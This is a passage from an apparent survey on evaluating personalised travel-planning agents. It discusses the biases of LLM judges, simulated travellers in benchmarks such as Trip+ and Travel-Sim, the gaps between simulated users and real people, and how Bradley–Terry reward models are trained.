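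Even so, 60% is low for a measurement that developers use to choose between planners. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 72% of the time, even though they had three options and the judges had only two. Stronger models released since this test may do better, but they can't always agree with every expert because the experts sometimes disagree with one another.

A weak judge can still rank planners correctly if its errors are random and there are enough comparisons. Suppose travellers prefer one planner's itineraries in 70% of pairs, and the judge picks the same itinerary as the traveller 60% of the time, whichever planner's itinerary the traveller prefers. The judge will then pick the better planner in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, of pairs. That planner's lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to eight, and detecting it would take over a thousand comparisons. If the judge's errors favour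 one kind of plan, it may rank the planners wrongly, and more comparisons will then make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Known biases and what the remedies leave behind

Bias towards the first position is the easiest bias to detect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes judges as prone to favouring the response they see first, and randomises the order to counter this. The bias probably arises because the model uses the first plan as the standard for judging the second. Its strength depends on the model and the prompt, so an evaluator should measure it by running a few hundred pairs in both orders and counting how many verdicts change.

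Suppose two planners are equally good, but in 20% of pairs the judge picks whichever itinerary comes first. If one planner's itinerary always comes first, it will win those 20% plus half of the other 80%, giving it a false lead of 60 to 40. Randomising the order removes this lead on average, but some individual verdicts will still be wrong. Judging each pair in both orders turns those verdicts into ties but requires twice as many judgements.

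Averaging the scores from both orders can still understate the difference between two plans near the top of the scale. Suppose the real plan deserves 5 and the generated one 4, and the judge gives an extra point to whichever comes first. Only the generated plan can benefit, because the real one already has the maximum score. The averages become 5 and 4.5, which halves the difference. This could matter in TripTailor, where the real itineraries averaged 4.19 out of 5.

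A judge may favour a longer answer because it offers more details that seem to meet the criteria. This bias is a bigger problem in travel planning than in most other tasks, because busier trips take more words to describe. Plan A has twelve sights and Plan B has six, so if each sight gets a short description, Plan A will be nearly twice as long. A judge with this bias would lean towards packed trips, even for the slow traveller.

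Cutting both plans to the same number of words would not be neutral either, because Plan B would then have twice as much detail about each sight and might look more thoughtful. A fixed format with the same number of words per stop is fairer, though the plan with more stops will still be longer. The evaluator can estimate the remaining bias by padding Plan B's descriptions without changing any activity. Any rise in its score would come from the added words.

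A judge may also favour plans from its own model, perhaps because their wording and choices match what it would have produced. It may share the planner's mistakes too, so a model that wrongly treats a distant village as an easy morning trip when planning will probably miss the error when judging.

The results from Qu and colleagues are consistent with models preferring their own plans but don't establish that they do. Every pair in their expert study included a plan by GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2, and those two models were also the least accurate pairwise judges, at 54.5% each. The three judges that had written none of the plans averaged 58.7%. Chance or weaker judgement could explain a gap of four points. A direct test would count how often a model chose its own plan when the experts had rejected it.

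TripTailor has the same overlap, since DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote plans and judged them. Together, they preferred 12.9% of GPT-4o's plans to the real ones, but 23.2% of those from o1-mini, which wasn't a judge. Self-preference can't have been the main influence on that comparison, but the combined figures don't show how each judge rated its own plans. The usual remedy is to choose judges that wrote none of the plans. Some risk remains because models from the same company, or trained on each other's output, may share habits.

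Style matters especially for personalisation, because a plan can sound personal without being so. In *APM* (2026), researchers told the model Qwen3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored the answers from 1 to 10. When the judge had no user profile to check the answers against, the personalisation score rose by 369%, from about 1.9 to 8.9, while the overall quality score fell by 20%.

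Giving the judge a profile helped but did not solve the problem. The false familiarity still raised the score by 12.5% when the profile was made of randomly chosen attributes. When the profile was a written persona, the score more than doubled, though only to 1.8. When the judge scored each preference separately, the average fell by only 1.8%.

In an itinerary, the trick might be a sentence such as "Because you love unhurried mornings, we start gently at the cathedral", followed by Plan A's usual four sights. An evaluator can remove such sentences and show the judge only the stops, times and prices, but this also removes useful explanations, such as why a restaurant is safe for someone with an allergy. Scoring each listed preference separately keeps the explanations but misses anything that isn't on the list, including the slow traveller's second dinner.

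Scores also tend to bunch together. If a judge spread its scores evenly over the 101 values from 0 to 100, two plans would tie about 1% of the time. Qu and colleagues' judges gave tied scores to 6% to 30% of pairs. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, found a similar pattern on five-point scales. They measured how widely models spread their probability over the five ratings, from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (spread evenly). Models trained to follow instructions averaged 0.27, compared with 0.92 for versions without that training.

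If the judge model's ratings bunch together, Plans A and B could both receive a 4 despite differing in quality. The evaluator can instead calculate an expected score from the probability the model gives each rating. Suppose the model gives Plan A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and Plan B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. Both plans would receive a 4 as a single rating, but their expected scores are 3.6 and 4.4. Not every company makes these probabilities available, and a very small difference in expected scores may still mean nothing.

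Pairwise judging avoids ties by forcing the judge to choose one plan. The pairwise prompt used by Qu and colleagues tells an uncertain judge to pick the clearer, more executable plan. When two plans suit the traveller equally well, the judge can therefore choose between them based on how they are written.

### The person the judge imagines

Even without these biases, the judge would have too little information about the traveller. Suppose the brisk traveller's profile describes a 68-year-old retired teacher who likes museums. It doesn't mention pace, yet the judge has to choose between Plans A and B. If the judge assumes that a retired teacher wants a gentle trip, it will choose Plan B and give a plausible explanation of why the plan suits the traveller.

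Some prompts encourage this kind of guess. The default judge prompt in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) tells a model without context that "it can be useful to speculate" about what the person prefers, and asks for one to three guesses. Models also guess when the prompt doesn't ask them to. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) reports that when a persona leaves out a characteristic, models tend to use a default that varies by model. Two judges could therefore disagree about a plan because they have made different assumptions about the person.

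Occhipinti and colleagues asked 23 openly available models to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without a profile, and compared the results with 43,402 ratings from 971 people. Without a profile, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White, college-educated people.

Adding a profile of a person's gender, age, race or education was meant to correct this, but often didn't. Among the 12 models trained to follow instructions, profiles brought the ratings closer to those of the described group in five, made no difference in two and made the match worse in the other five. Profiles helped larger models no more than smaller ones.

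The direction of the errors suggests stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored texts 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but describing the rater as Black raised the instructed models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, yet describing the rater as a woman raised the models' scores by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average, but describing the rater as Asian raised the models' politeness scores.

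These were ratings of short texts, so the figures don't apply to travel. Age profiles had no reliable effect on the instructed models, so a judge might not make this mistake with the retired teacher. But the study gives evaluators good reason to check, by running the same comparison with and without a detail such as age or gender. If the verdict changes, they can ask whether that detail should matter for this trip.

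The plan itself can also trigger stereotypes in the judge. *BiasScope* (2026) lists cultural bias, a tendency to favour answers that fit Western or dominant values, among the known faults of LLM judges. A judge with this bias might mark down a day that a family has arranged around prayer times, because the gaps between sights look like poor use of time.

### Predicting a real person's choice

The most direct way to test a personalised judge is to ask it to predict choices that real people have already made. Dong, Hu and Collier did this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024). They gave four models a description of a person, a question and two responses, and asked which response the person would prefer. They also asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100, and counted 80 or more as high. GPT-4, the best of the four on average, gave these results:

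| Source of the real answers | Accuracy on all cases | Share with high certainty | Accuracy when certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts that reveal personal details | 95% | 46% | 94% |
| Choices between chatbot answers, from 75 countries | 73% | 12% | 90% |
| US opinion surveys | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Reactions to distressing news articles | 59% | 1% | 100% (four cases) |

Guessing would give 50%. The Reddit cases are easy because one response clearly matches something in the profile, as when a person who enjoys the outdoors is paired with "I love hiking". Doing well on them shows that a judge can match words to a description. The surveys and news articles are closer to the usual problem in travel, where the profile gives some information about the person but not enough to determine what they would prefer.

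People given the same profiles were about as accurate as GPT-4. Dong and colleagues hired three strangers to answer each of 300 survey questions, and the majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. This suggests that the profiles limited accuracy more than the model's reasoning did. It also means that an LLM judge can agree closely with hired raters even when both are wrong about the person described.

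### Letting the judge abstain

If the profile doesn't contain the answer, it is better for a judge to say so than to invent a preference. Dong and colleagues first tried adding a tie option, but the models rarely chose it. With this option, GPT-4 was right 41.7% of the time on the news articles, compared with 33% for random choice among three answers. Asking the models to rate their certainty worked better. On the surveys, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when its certainty was high and 60% when it was low.

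However, few verdicts remained. If the pattern in the surveys held, an evaluator with 1,000 itinerary comparisons would keep about 160. These would also be a biased sample, mostly cases where the profile clearly favours one plan. A judge could confidently choose Plan A for someone whose profile lists "packed schedule", then abstain on every comparison that depends on subtler tastes. Two planners might tie on the confident cases even if one were much better on the rest.

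High certainty doesn't always come from information about the person. When Dong and colleagues reduced the profile to the person's religion, the number of survey questions about which GPT-4 was highly certain fell from 480 to ten, out of 3,015, which was sensible given the lost information. On the chatbot answers, however, the number fell only from 120 to 92, and accuracy on those 92 was still 88%. In many of these cases, one answer was probably better for almost anyone. A travel judge would be just as certain that a pleasant plan beats one with a four-hour wait at a bus station, but choosing correctly there would be no evidence of personalisation.

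Some models also give certainty ratings that are barely related to their accuracy. On the surveys, GPT-3.5 was correct about 57% of the time when it was highly certain and 58% when it was not. Before using a certainty threshold, an evaluator should therefore check on cases with known answers that accuracy rises with certainty. The evaluator should then report how often the judge abstained, because 80% accuracy on a sixth of the comparisons is very different from 80% on all of them.

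### Giving the judge a person's past choices

A model may learn more about a person from their earlier judgements than from a description of the person. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained raters to choose between pairs of chatbot answers or stay neutral, and collected 4,200 choices. They then showed a model up to eight of a rater's earlier choices and asked it to predict new ones. In some versions, they also gave the model the rater's spoken explanations or a record of their clicks.

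The explanations improved predictions most. With eight explained examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 58.1% of choices about which answer was less harmful and 55.8% of choices about which was more helpful, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% without examples. The click records tended to make predictions worse. This suggests that an evaluator of travel plans could benefit from asking a traveller to explain a few choices between itineraries, even though the explanations took about five times as long to collect as the click records.

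Part of any such gain could come from seeing examples of the task, regardless of who made the choices. To check this, He and colleagues gave the models another rater's examples. Across all settings, examples from the right person were better by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 4.4 points for helpfulness, so the models had learned a little about the individual.

For each rater, He and colleagues also tried simply predicting the answer that person gave most often, such as "neutral", every time. The models were not significantly better than this simpler method. However, when a rater disagreed with the majority, the models were still right in about 36% of cases, while a prediction based on the majority was always wrong. The slow traveller would often disagree with the majority if most people preferred Plan A.

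Raters who often stayed neutral or disagreed with others were the hardest to predict. This is a problem for personalised evaluation because people with unusual tastes have the most to gain from it. A judge that is accurate on average may still be inaccurate for a traveller who prefers a slow pace, so evaluators should report accuracy for each person as well as overall.

### When a high score reflects a shared profile

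Balepur and colleagues compared language-model judges with users of a tool that writes research reports. The tool reads papers that a researcher has chosen, infers a profile, and suggests ways to tailor the report. Judges that saw invented users' papers preferred the tailored suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. But when five real researchers tried an early version, they liked the two kinds about equally, at around 60% each.

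Five people are too few to settle the matter, but the difference has a plausible explanation. The judge checked whether the suggestions matched the profile, which suggestions written from the profile will nearly always do, whereas the researchers decided whether they wanted the suggestions. In later interviews with 21 users, the team found errors that their automatic scores had missed, such as profiles that overstated a person's expertise. Four LLM judges then tried to predict these users' satisfaction ratings, and none did better than always guessing the most common rating.

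The travel study by Nimasha and colleagues, which used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o as both planner and judge, has the same weakness. The judge's prompt tells it to rate only how well the plan fits the request and the profile, and to ignore dates, budget and transport, which is reasonable because other checks cover them. The prompt's example is a 25-year-old data analyst who loves painting and cooks Italian food. In the sample answer, a plan with art museums and Italian restaurants gets 5 out of 5.

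This example teaches the judge to look for the profile's words in the plan. Someone who paints may well enjoy galleries, but a person who cooks Italian food at home might want to eat something else on holiday. A planner that repeats every interest in the profile would score highly whether or not the plan suited the person. Much of the rise from 40% to 87% when the planner received the profile may simply show that the planner used the profile's text.

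Self-preference is less likely to explain that gain, because GPT-4o wrote both sets of plans and a general bias towards its own style would have raised both scores. The more serious problem is that the planner and the judge would share assumptions about the traveller. If GPT-4o wrongly assumes that every painter loves museums, it will make that mistake in the plan and then give the plan a higher score for it.

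Nimasha and colleagues compared the judge with three human raters and found strong agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.82). But those raters knew no more about the travellers than GPT-4o did, and the plans were deliberately varied, which made agreement easier. The study then uses the judge for finer distinctions, such as a fall from 87% to 79% when the planner ran without the component that checks its drafts. Agreement on obvious cases is little evidence that an eight-point difference is real.

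An easy check would be to score each plan twice, once with the right profile and once with somebody else's. The painter's trip should score well for the painter and badly for a rock climber who dislikes museums. If it scored 4 for both, the judge would be scoring something other than fit. The same check works with Plans A and B, where a useful judge must choose the other plan when the slow traveller's profile replaces the brisk traveller's.

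## Simulating the traveller

An LLM judge usually reads a plan and judges it as a whole. A simulated traveller is a language model prompted to go through the plan one activity at a time, as a particular person would, and report how tired, rushed, uncomfortable, worried about money or pleased that person would be. This can catch problems that build up over several activities. The slow traveller might enjoy any one of Plan A's four daily sights on its own but be miserable by the fourth.

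In 2024, Chen, Ge and colleagues evaluated TravelAgent with both simulated users and people. More recent benchmarks, such as Trip+, simulate the traveller going through each activity.

### How Trip+ rates a trip

The simulator in Trip+ receives the conversation so far, the traveller's profile, information about the city and its weather, and the itinerary. It also gets a timeline that a program extracts from the itinerary, with the time, cost and basic facts of each activity. Chen and colleagues kept these facts neutral. For example, the timeline can show that a transfer is long, but the model has to decide whether it is too long for this traveller.

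The prompt tells the model that it is the traveller. It also forbids the model to invent delays, crowds or bad restaurants, and to check again whether places exist or prices are right, since other parts of the benchmark do that. The model then scores five dimensions from 1 to 5:

| Dimension | What can lower it | Meaning of 3 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical comfort | Long walks, missing rest | Tiring but acceptable | Severe strain, or a clash with mobility needs |
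| Environmental comfort | Heat, rain, altitude, crowds | Noticeable but tolerable | Severe conditions that the plan ignores |
| Schedule comfort | Tight connections, late meals | Workable, with little slack | Impractical, with repeated rushing |
| Budget comfort | Costs near or over the limit | Neither stressful nor comfortable | Over budget or very stressful |
| Preference satisfaction | Unsuitable or repetitive choices | Partly matches the traveller's tastes | Clearly conflicts with them |

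The model scores each activity on the dimensions that apply to it, then scores the whole trip on the same five. Trip+ averages the whole-trip scores that apply and rescales the result:

Simulation score = (average score − 1) ÷ 4

An average of 1 becomes a simulation score of 0, 3 becomes 0.5 and 5 becomes 1. Suppose a model playing the slow traveller gives Plan A 2 for physical comfort, 2 for schedule, 3 for environment and 3 for preferences, and budget doesn't apply. The average is 2.5, so the simulation score is 0.375.

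Chen and colleagues have four small models rate each trip separately: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.6-27B. Trip+ takes the median, the average of the middle two scores, so one unusually low or high score has little effect.

Repetitive choices can lower the score for preference satisfaction, so the second dinner could count against Plan B unless the profile or the conversation mentions the favourite restaurant.

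### A traveller who can abandon the plan

Trip+ rates the itinerary as written, however tired the traveller becomes. *Plan Your Travel and Travel with Your Plan* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Travel-Sim, a benchmark in which the traveller can deviate from the itinerary. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the traveller and chooses at each step whether to move on, rest, eat or go sightseeing. A map service supplies journey times and fares, and a second model uses real travel blog posts to simulate each visit.

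Each traveller also has a stamina score that carries over from one activity to the next. An elderly couple starts with 6.5 points, loses 1.5 for every hour of sightseeing and regains 0.5 with each meal. A 32-year-old man starts with 8.5, loses 1 an hour and regains 1 with each meal. Anyone who falls below 2 has to rest or eat before continuing a visit.

Suppose the slow traveller follows the couple's rules and the brisk one follows the young man's. If every sight takes 90 minutes and there are two meals a day, the rules give these totals, leaving out transport and rests:

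| Traveller | Plan A (four sights a day) | Plan B (two sights a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.5 − 9 + 1 = −1.5 | 6.5 − 4.5 + 1 = 3.0 |
| Brisk | 8.5 − 6 + 2 = 4.5 | 8.5 − 3 + 2 = 7.5 |

The slow traveller can't finish a day of Plan A without extra rest. After two sights and lunch they have 2.5 stamina points left, enough for 20 minutes at the third sight. The brisk traveller can finish either plan, so a preference for Plan A has to come from the model's ratings of interest and enjoyment rather than from stamina.

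In one example, a simulated elderly couple arrives in Beijing at ten in the morning, rests, has lunch and spends four hours around the Shichahai lakes. They finish with 0.87 points and go back to the hotel, skipping the hot pot dinner in the plan. Nobody programmed them to skip it. The plan had suggested an optional 30-minute boat ride, but the couple took an hour-long one when they were already tired. The planner's score therefore depends partly on the simulated traveller's decisions.

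Travel-Sim measures feasibility by comparing the planned timeline with the simulated one, so a skipped dinner lowers the score. Its personalisation score combines the traveller's ratings after each sight, each day and the whole trip.

Yang and colleagues report 92% agreement between these ratings and three human reviewers. However, the reviewers saw the simulator's scores before choosing whether to keep or change them, which makes agreement more likely. They still lowered the average on all five aspects of the trip, and the overall score fell from 81.4 to 75.0. Cost fell the most, from 87.6 to 74.5, because the simulated travellers bought too many expensive souvenirs and sometimes got a group's total wrong. The overall drop of 6.4 points is more than twice the 2.8-point gap between the top two planners in one of the paper's comparisons. If the simulator overrates every planner by the same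 amount, their order won't change, but the reviewers checked only one planner's plans.

### Travellers who answer questions

Other simulated users talk with the agent before it makes a plan, to test whether it can find out what they want. *UserBench* (2025) has about a hundred preferences for flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, each with indirect ways of expressing it. The simulated user reveals its preferences gradually. A user who wants a direct flight might say only that they hate running between gates.

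*Towards Full Delegation* (2024) describes travellers built from 54 characteristics, such as a preferred airline or a need for disabled access. The agent succeeds if it discovers which of these matter most to the traveller. A survey of 1,385 real travellers helped the researchers choose realistic priorities.

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TravelBench, a benchmark that uses real requests to the Chinese map service Amap. In 500 of them, the agent needs to ask the user something. GPT-4.1 plays the user, and only it sees the user's profile. The preferences in the profile come from anonymised records of real users, but a language model invented other details, such as family and lifestyle. A separate LLM judge scores the conversation, including whether the agent asked useful questions without asking too many.

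Testing an agent in conversation can reveal weaknesses that don't show up when the request is complete. DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9 out of 100 on requests where it didn't need to ask questions and 35.7 on requests where it did, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 83 on both.

An agent could learn about the slow traveller's favourite restaurant by asking whether there is anywhere they would like to go back to. A simulated user can answer correctly only if the restaurant is in its profile. Otherwise it may make up an answer, and the agent will be scored on how it handles an invented preference. A simulated user can also make the test too easy by volunteering everything in its first message, which leaves the agent nothing to ask.

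Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with human scorers. They also had people check 100 of the requests labelled as needing a conversation, and the checkers agreed with 95 of the labels. Neither check shows whether a real Amap user would have replied as GPT-4.1 did. This matters more when developers also train agents on simulated users, as *UserRL* (2025) does with UserBench's, because an agent may learn behaviour that works only on the simulator.

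### What the checks on Trip+ show

Chen and colleagues first checked whether the four models that play the traveller rank the 18 planners in a similar order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.652 over the six pairs of models. With 18 planners, this means two models typically place the same planner about four positions apart. They would probably place mostly the same planners near the top, but one might rank a planner third and the other rank it seventh.

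The next check was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent several sets of scores are when combined. For k judges:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the judges' separate variances ÷ variance of their total score)

If the judges' scores are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If their scores rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. Alpha was 0.833 for Trip+, which researchers usually consider good.

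Alpha also rises with the number of judges. If the four models' scores vary by similar amounts, an alpha of 0.833 implies an average correlation of only about 0.55 between any two of them. Ten models with the same average correlation would give an alpha of 0.93.

Both statistics use each planner's average score over many trips, so the models could agree about the planners while often disagreeing about whether a particular trip is tiring. Even agreement on individual trips would be evidence of reliability, not validity. If all four models wrongly assume that older people dislike evening events, they will agree but misjudge the traveller who booked the trip to hear an opera.

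For the last check, human reviewers read the simulator's reasons for its scores on 1,825 activities from 50 itineraries. They judged 93.0% of the scores and reasons to be consistent with the activity, the profile, the evidence and the scoring guide. The simulator therefore usually follows its instructions, but the itineraries averaged 36.5 activities with five scores each, so a 7% error rate means about 13 faulty scores per trip. In one case, the simulator treated a 9:02 start as early and gave 2 for schedule comfort. In other cases, it ignored the weather during outdoor visits or marked down cheap activities for their cost.

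The reviewers checked the scores for individual activities, but the published result comes from separate scores for the whole trip. More importantly, a reason that is consistent with the traveller's profile is not evidence that a real traveller would feel the same. For example, "This traveller tires easily and has just walked for an hour, so physical comfort is 2" follows from the profile, but the person might have loved the walk and hardly noticed the effort. Chen and colleagues write that their simulations "should never substitute for actual human feedback".

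### Eighteen planners with almost the same score

The simulation scores of the 18 planners run from 0.4755 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.5184 for GPT-5.4. Scores for hard constraints run from 0.46 to 0.90, a range about ten times as wide. On the original scale, the simulation scores run from 2.90 to 3.07, so every planner's trips are, on average, close to "acceptable".

A narrow range can still produce a meaningful ranking if the measurement is precise enough. If each planner's scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across 153 trips, one for each conversation in the benchmark, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two planners would be about 0.022. GPT-5.4 would then be clearly ahead of the bottom seven planners, but not of the ten just behind it. Comparing planners trip by trip could reduce the margin, because some trips are harder than others, but it would not remove any bias in the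 simulator.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the lowest scores for feasibility and hard constraints, yet it came fourth in the simulation, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in eighth. This may be partly because the simulator doesn't check facts, so a relaxing afternoon at a closed museum can still score well. Chance may also explain some of it. Choosing a planner by its simulation score alone would be a mistake.

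The planners may have similar scores because their trips are about equally tiring. The models playing the traveller may also tend to give scores near the middle of the scale, although they are instructed not to use 3 as a default. Averaging could hide differences, because a comfortable but dull trip and an exciting but tiring one can both average 3. Reporting the five dimensions separately would show these differences.

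An evaluator could test whether the simulator is sensitive enough by making a comfortable plan worse, for example by removing every rest and ending each day at midnight. If the score hardly changes, the simulator can't detect even large faults. If the score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, similar scores for different planners are more likely to mean that the planners are similar.

The simulator also found fatigue in 97% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's valid plans. Like the 99% with pacing faults, this figure is less alarming than it looks if one tiring activity is enough for a plan to be counted.

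### Simulated users and the people they stand for

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out the same 165 tasks as 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

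The simulators were easier to deal with than people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and complain less. On a 0 to 100 index of similarity to people, which combines behaviour, task results and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

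More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt meant to make GPT-5 mini more realistic. Some of its behaviours became more human, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The study also asked people and models to rate the service, which is closer to what a simulated traveller does. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. The gap was especially large for how human the agent seemed and whether the customer would use it again, but GPT-5.1 rated task success slightly lower than people did. Because a simulator's ratings can be too high on one question and too low on another, subtracting a fixed amount from all its scores would not correct them.

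In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench's retail tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first showed that the choice of simulator affects the result. With the same agent, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The comparison with people used 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. Its average with the simulated user was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% with American participants. But at some difficulty levels the simulated rate was far too low or far too high. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The gap between simulated and human success rates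 averaged 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would probably appear even without real users. Seshadri and colleagues chose those tasks because the agent had failed them five times out of five, and a sixth attempt might succeed. This is less likely to explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, because 60% was already below the simulated success rate of about 68% over all the retail tasks.

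The simulator also represented some groups better than others. The average gap was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 points in India and 15.6 in Kenya. This is a particular problem when evaluating personalised plans, because a planner may seem to serve one kind of traveller better than another because the simulator imitates the first kind better.

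These studies are about customer service, and the human participants were acting out written instructions. Nobody took a trip, so the figures can't be used to correct a simulated traveller's fatigue score. But the studies show that a simulator can sound plausible and still give the wrong success rate, which is a good reason not to trust simulated travellers without a similar comparison with real people.

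### Finding the bad hour

Simulation still allows comparisons that human testing can't. A real person can visit a city for the first time only once, but an evaluator can send the same simulated traveller on Plan A and then on Plan B with no memory of Plan A. The evaluator can also change one detail, such as the weather, and run the trip again. The results are only approximately repeatable, though, because companies update and withdraw their models.

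Simulating many kinds of traveller is also cheap. Travel-Sim combines 16 types of traveller with seven cities, and one run through all 112 combinations costs about $12. Evaluators can include situations that would be unkind to put real people through, such as a long walk with a small child during a heatwave.

The most useful result may be the record of each activity, because a developer can't tell what to change from a single score of 0.375 for Plan A. If the record shows that the slow traveller's physical comfort falls from 4 in the morning to 2 after the third sight and 1 after the fourth, the developer knows where to add a rest or remove a sight.

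Huang and colleagues give this kind of record to the travellers themselves. In AlterAtlas, which plans one-day walks, users can move through the day on a 3D map and see where each member of the group would be and how they might feel. They also get a list of suggested improvements. Mistakes matter less here because travellers who know their companions can ignore wrong predictions about them.

A developer has no such person to ask but can often check the cause of a low score. If comfort drops at 3 p.m. in many plans, the timeline may show that the planner keeps putting a 50-minute transfer straight after lunch. A program can confirm this from the times and distances, so the developer can fix it without trusting the simulated traveller's feelings.

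## Training a reward model on comparisons

A reward model is trained once on a fixed set of comparisons and can then score any number of new plans with very little further work, whereas human judges, LLM judges and simulated travellers have to assess each new plan from scratch. The meaning of its scores depends on who made the comparisons and what they were comparing.

### From choices to scores

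Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It gives each plan a score, r, and treats e^r as the plan's strength. The probability that someone chooses Plan A over Plan B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(A) − r(B)

Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each comparison then adds this much to the total, where g is now the chosen plan's score minus the rejected plan's:

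Loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−g))

| Score gap in favour of the chosen plan | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each comparison changes the scores. Its size is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the traveller's choice. A choice assigned 88% therefore has a weight of 0.12, while one assigned 12% has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. An unlikely choice gets the same weight whether it reflects an unusual preference or a careless click.

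A modern reward model is a language model that takes a request and a plan as input and outputs a single number as the plan's score. Training adjusts the language model itself, so it can score plans that nobody has compared.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two plans for the same request, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the worse answer to the first prompt scores 99 points more than the better answer to the second. So a plan for Rome that scores 3.1 isn't necessarily better than a plan for Oslo that scores 2.4. An evaluator should compare plans for the same request and count the wins, rather than compare the average scores of planners that worked on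 different requests.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that learning is more efficient when the comparisons connect the items well. If raters compared packed plans only with other packed plans, and relaxed plans only with other relaxed ones, their choices would give no direct evidence of whether anyone prefers a packed plan to a relaxed one.

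### One score for everyone

Suppose that 60% of travellers always prefer the packed Plan A, the other 40% always prefer the relaxed Plan B, and the model can't see who is asking. If it predicts Plan A with probability P, its average loss is:

Average loss = −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

The average loss is lowest when P is 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. The model then matches the population's 60/40 split exactly, but it ranks the packed plan first for everyone, including the 40% who would hate it. Its average loss is 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 it would get by treating every choice as a coin toss. A model given each traveller's group could bring the loss close to zero.

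The same gap of 0.4 would result if every traveller were undecided and chose Plan A six times out of ten. In that population, knowing who was asking wouldn't help. The pooled score is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs several choices from each person to find out whether there is anything to personalise.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) looked for such differences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. For 115 active users, it compared the chatbot ranking implied by each person's choices with the ranking from everyone's choices. The correlation averaged only 0.043 and ranged from −0.55 to 0.75 across users. Taken at face value, this means the pooled ranking was almost useless for predicting what an individual user liked, but each person's ranking of many chatbots rests on few comparisons, and noise alone would push the correlation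 towards zero. A different rating method, Elo, showed much less divergence for the same users, so the result depends partly on the method.

### What TripTailor's reward model learned

Pooling is a problem even when real people make the comparisons. In TripTailor, nobody made them.

Shen and colleagues trained their reward model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with the Bradley–Terry loss. They drew the comparison pairs from their collection of real itineraries. A language model had already written a matching request for each itinerary. It was told to state the exact budget, meal prices, dates and length of the trip, and to describe the pace and the types of attraction and food without naming any place.

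In each training pair, the preferred plan is the itinerary the language model used to write the request. To find the rejected plan, Shen and colleagues searched for a similarly worded request with the same departure city, destination and length, and took the itinerary used to write that request.

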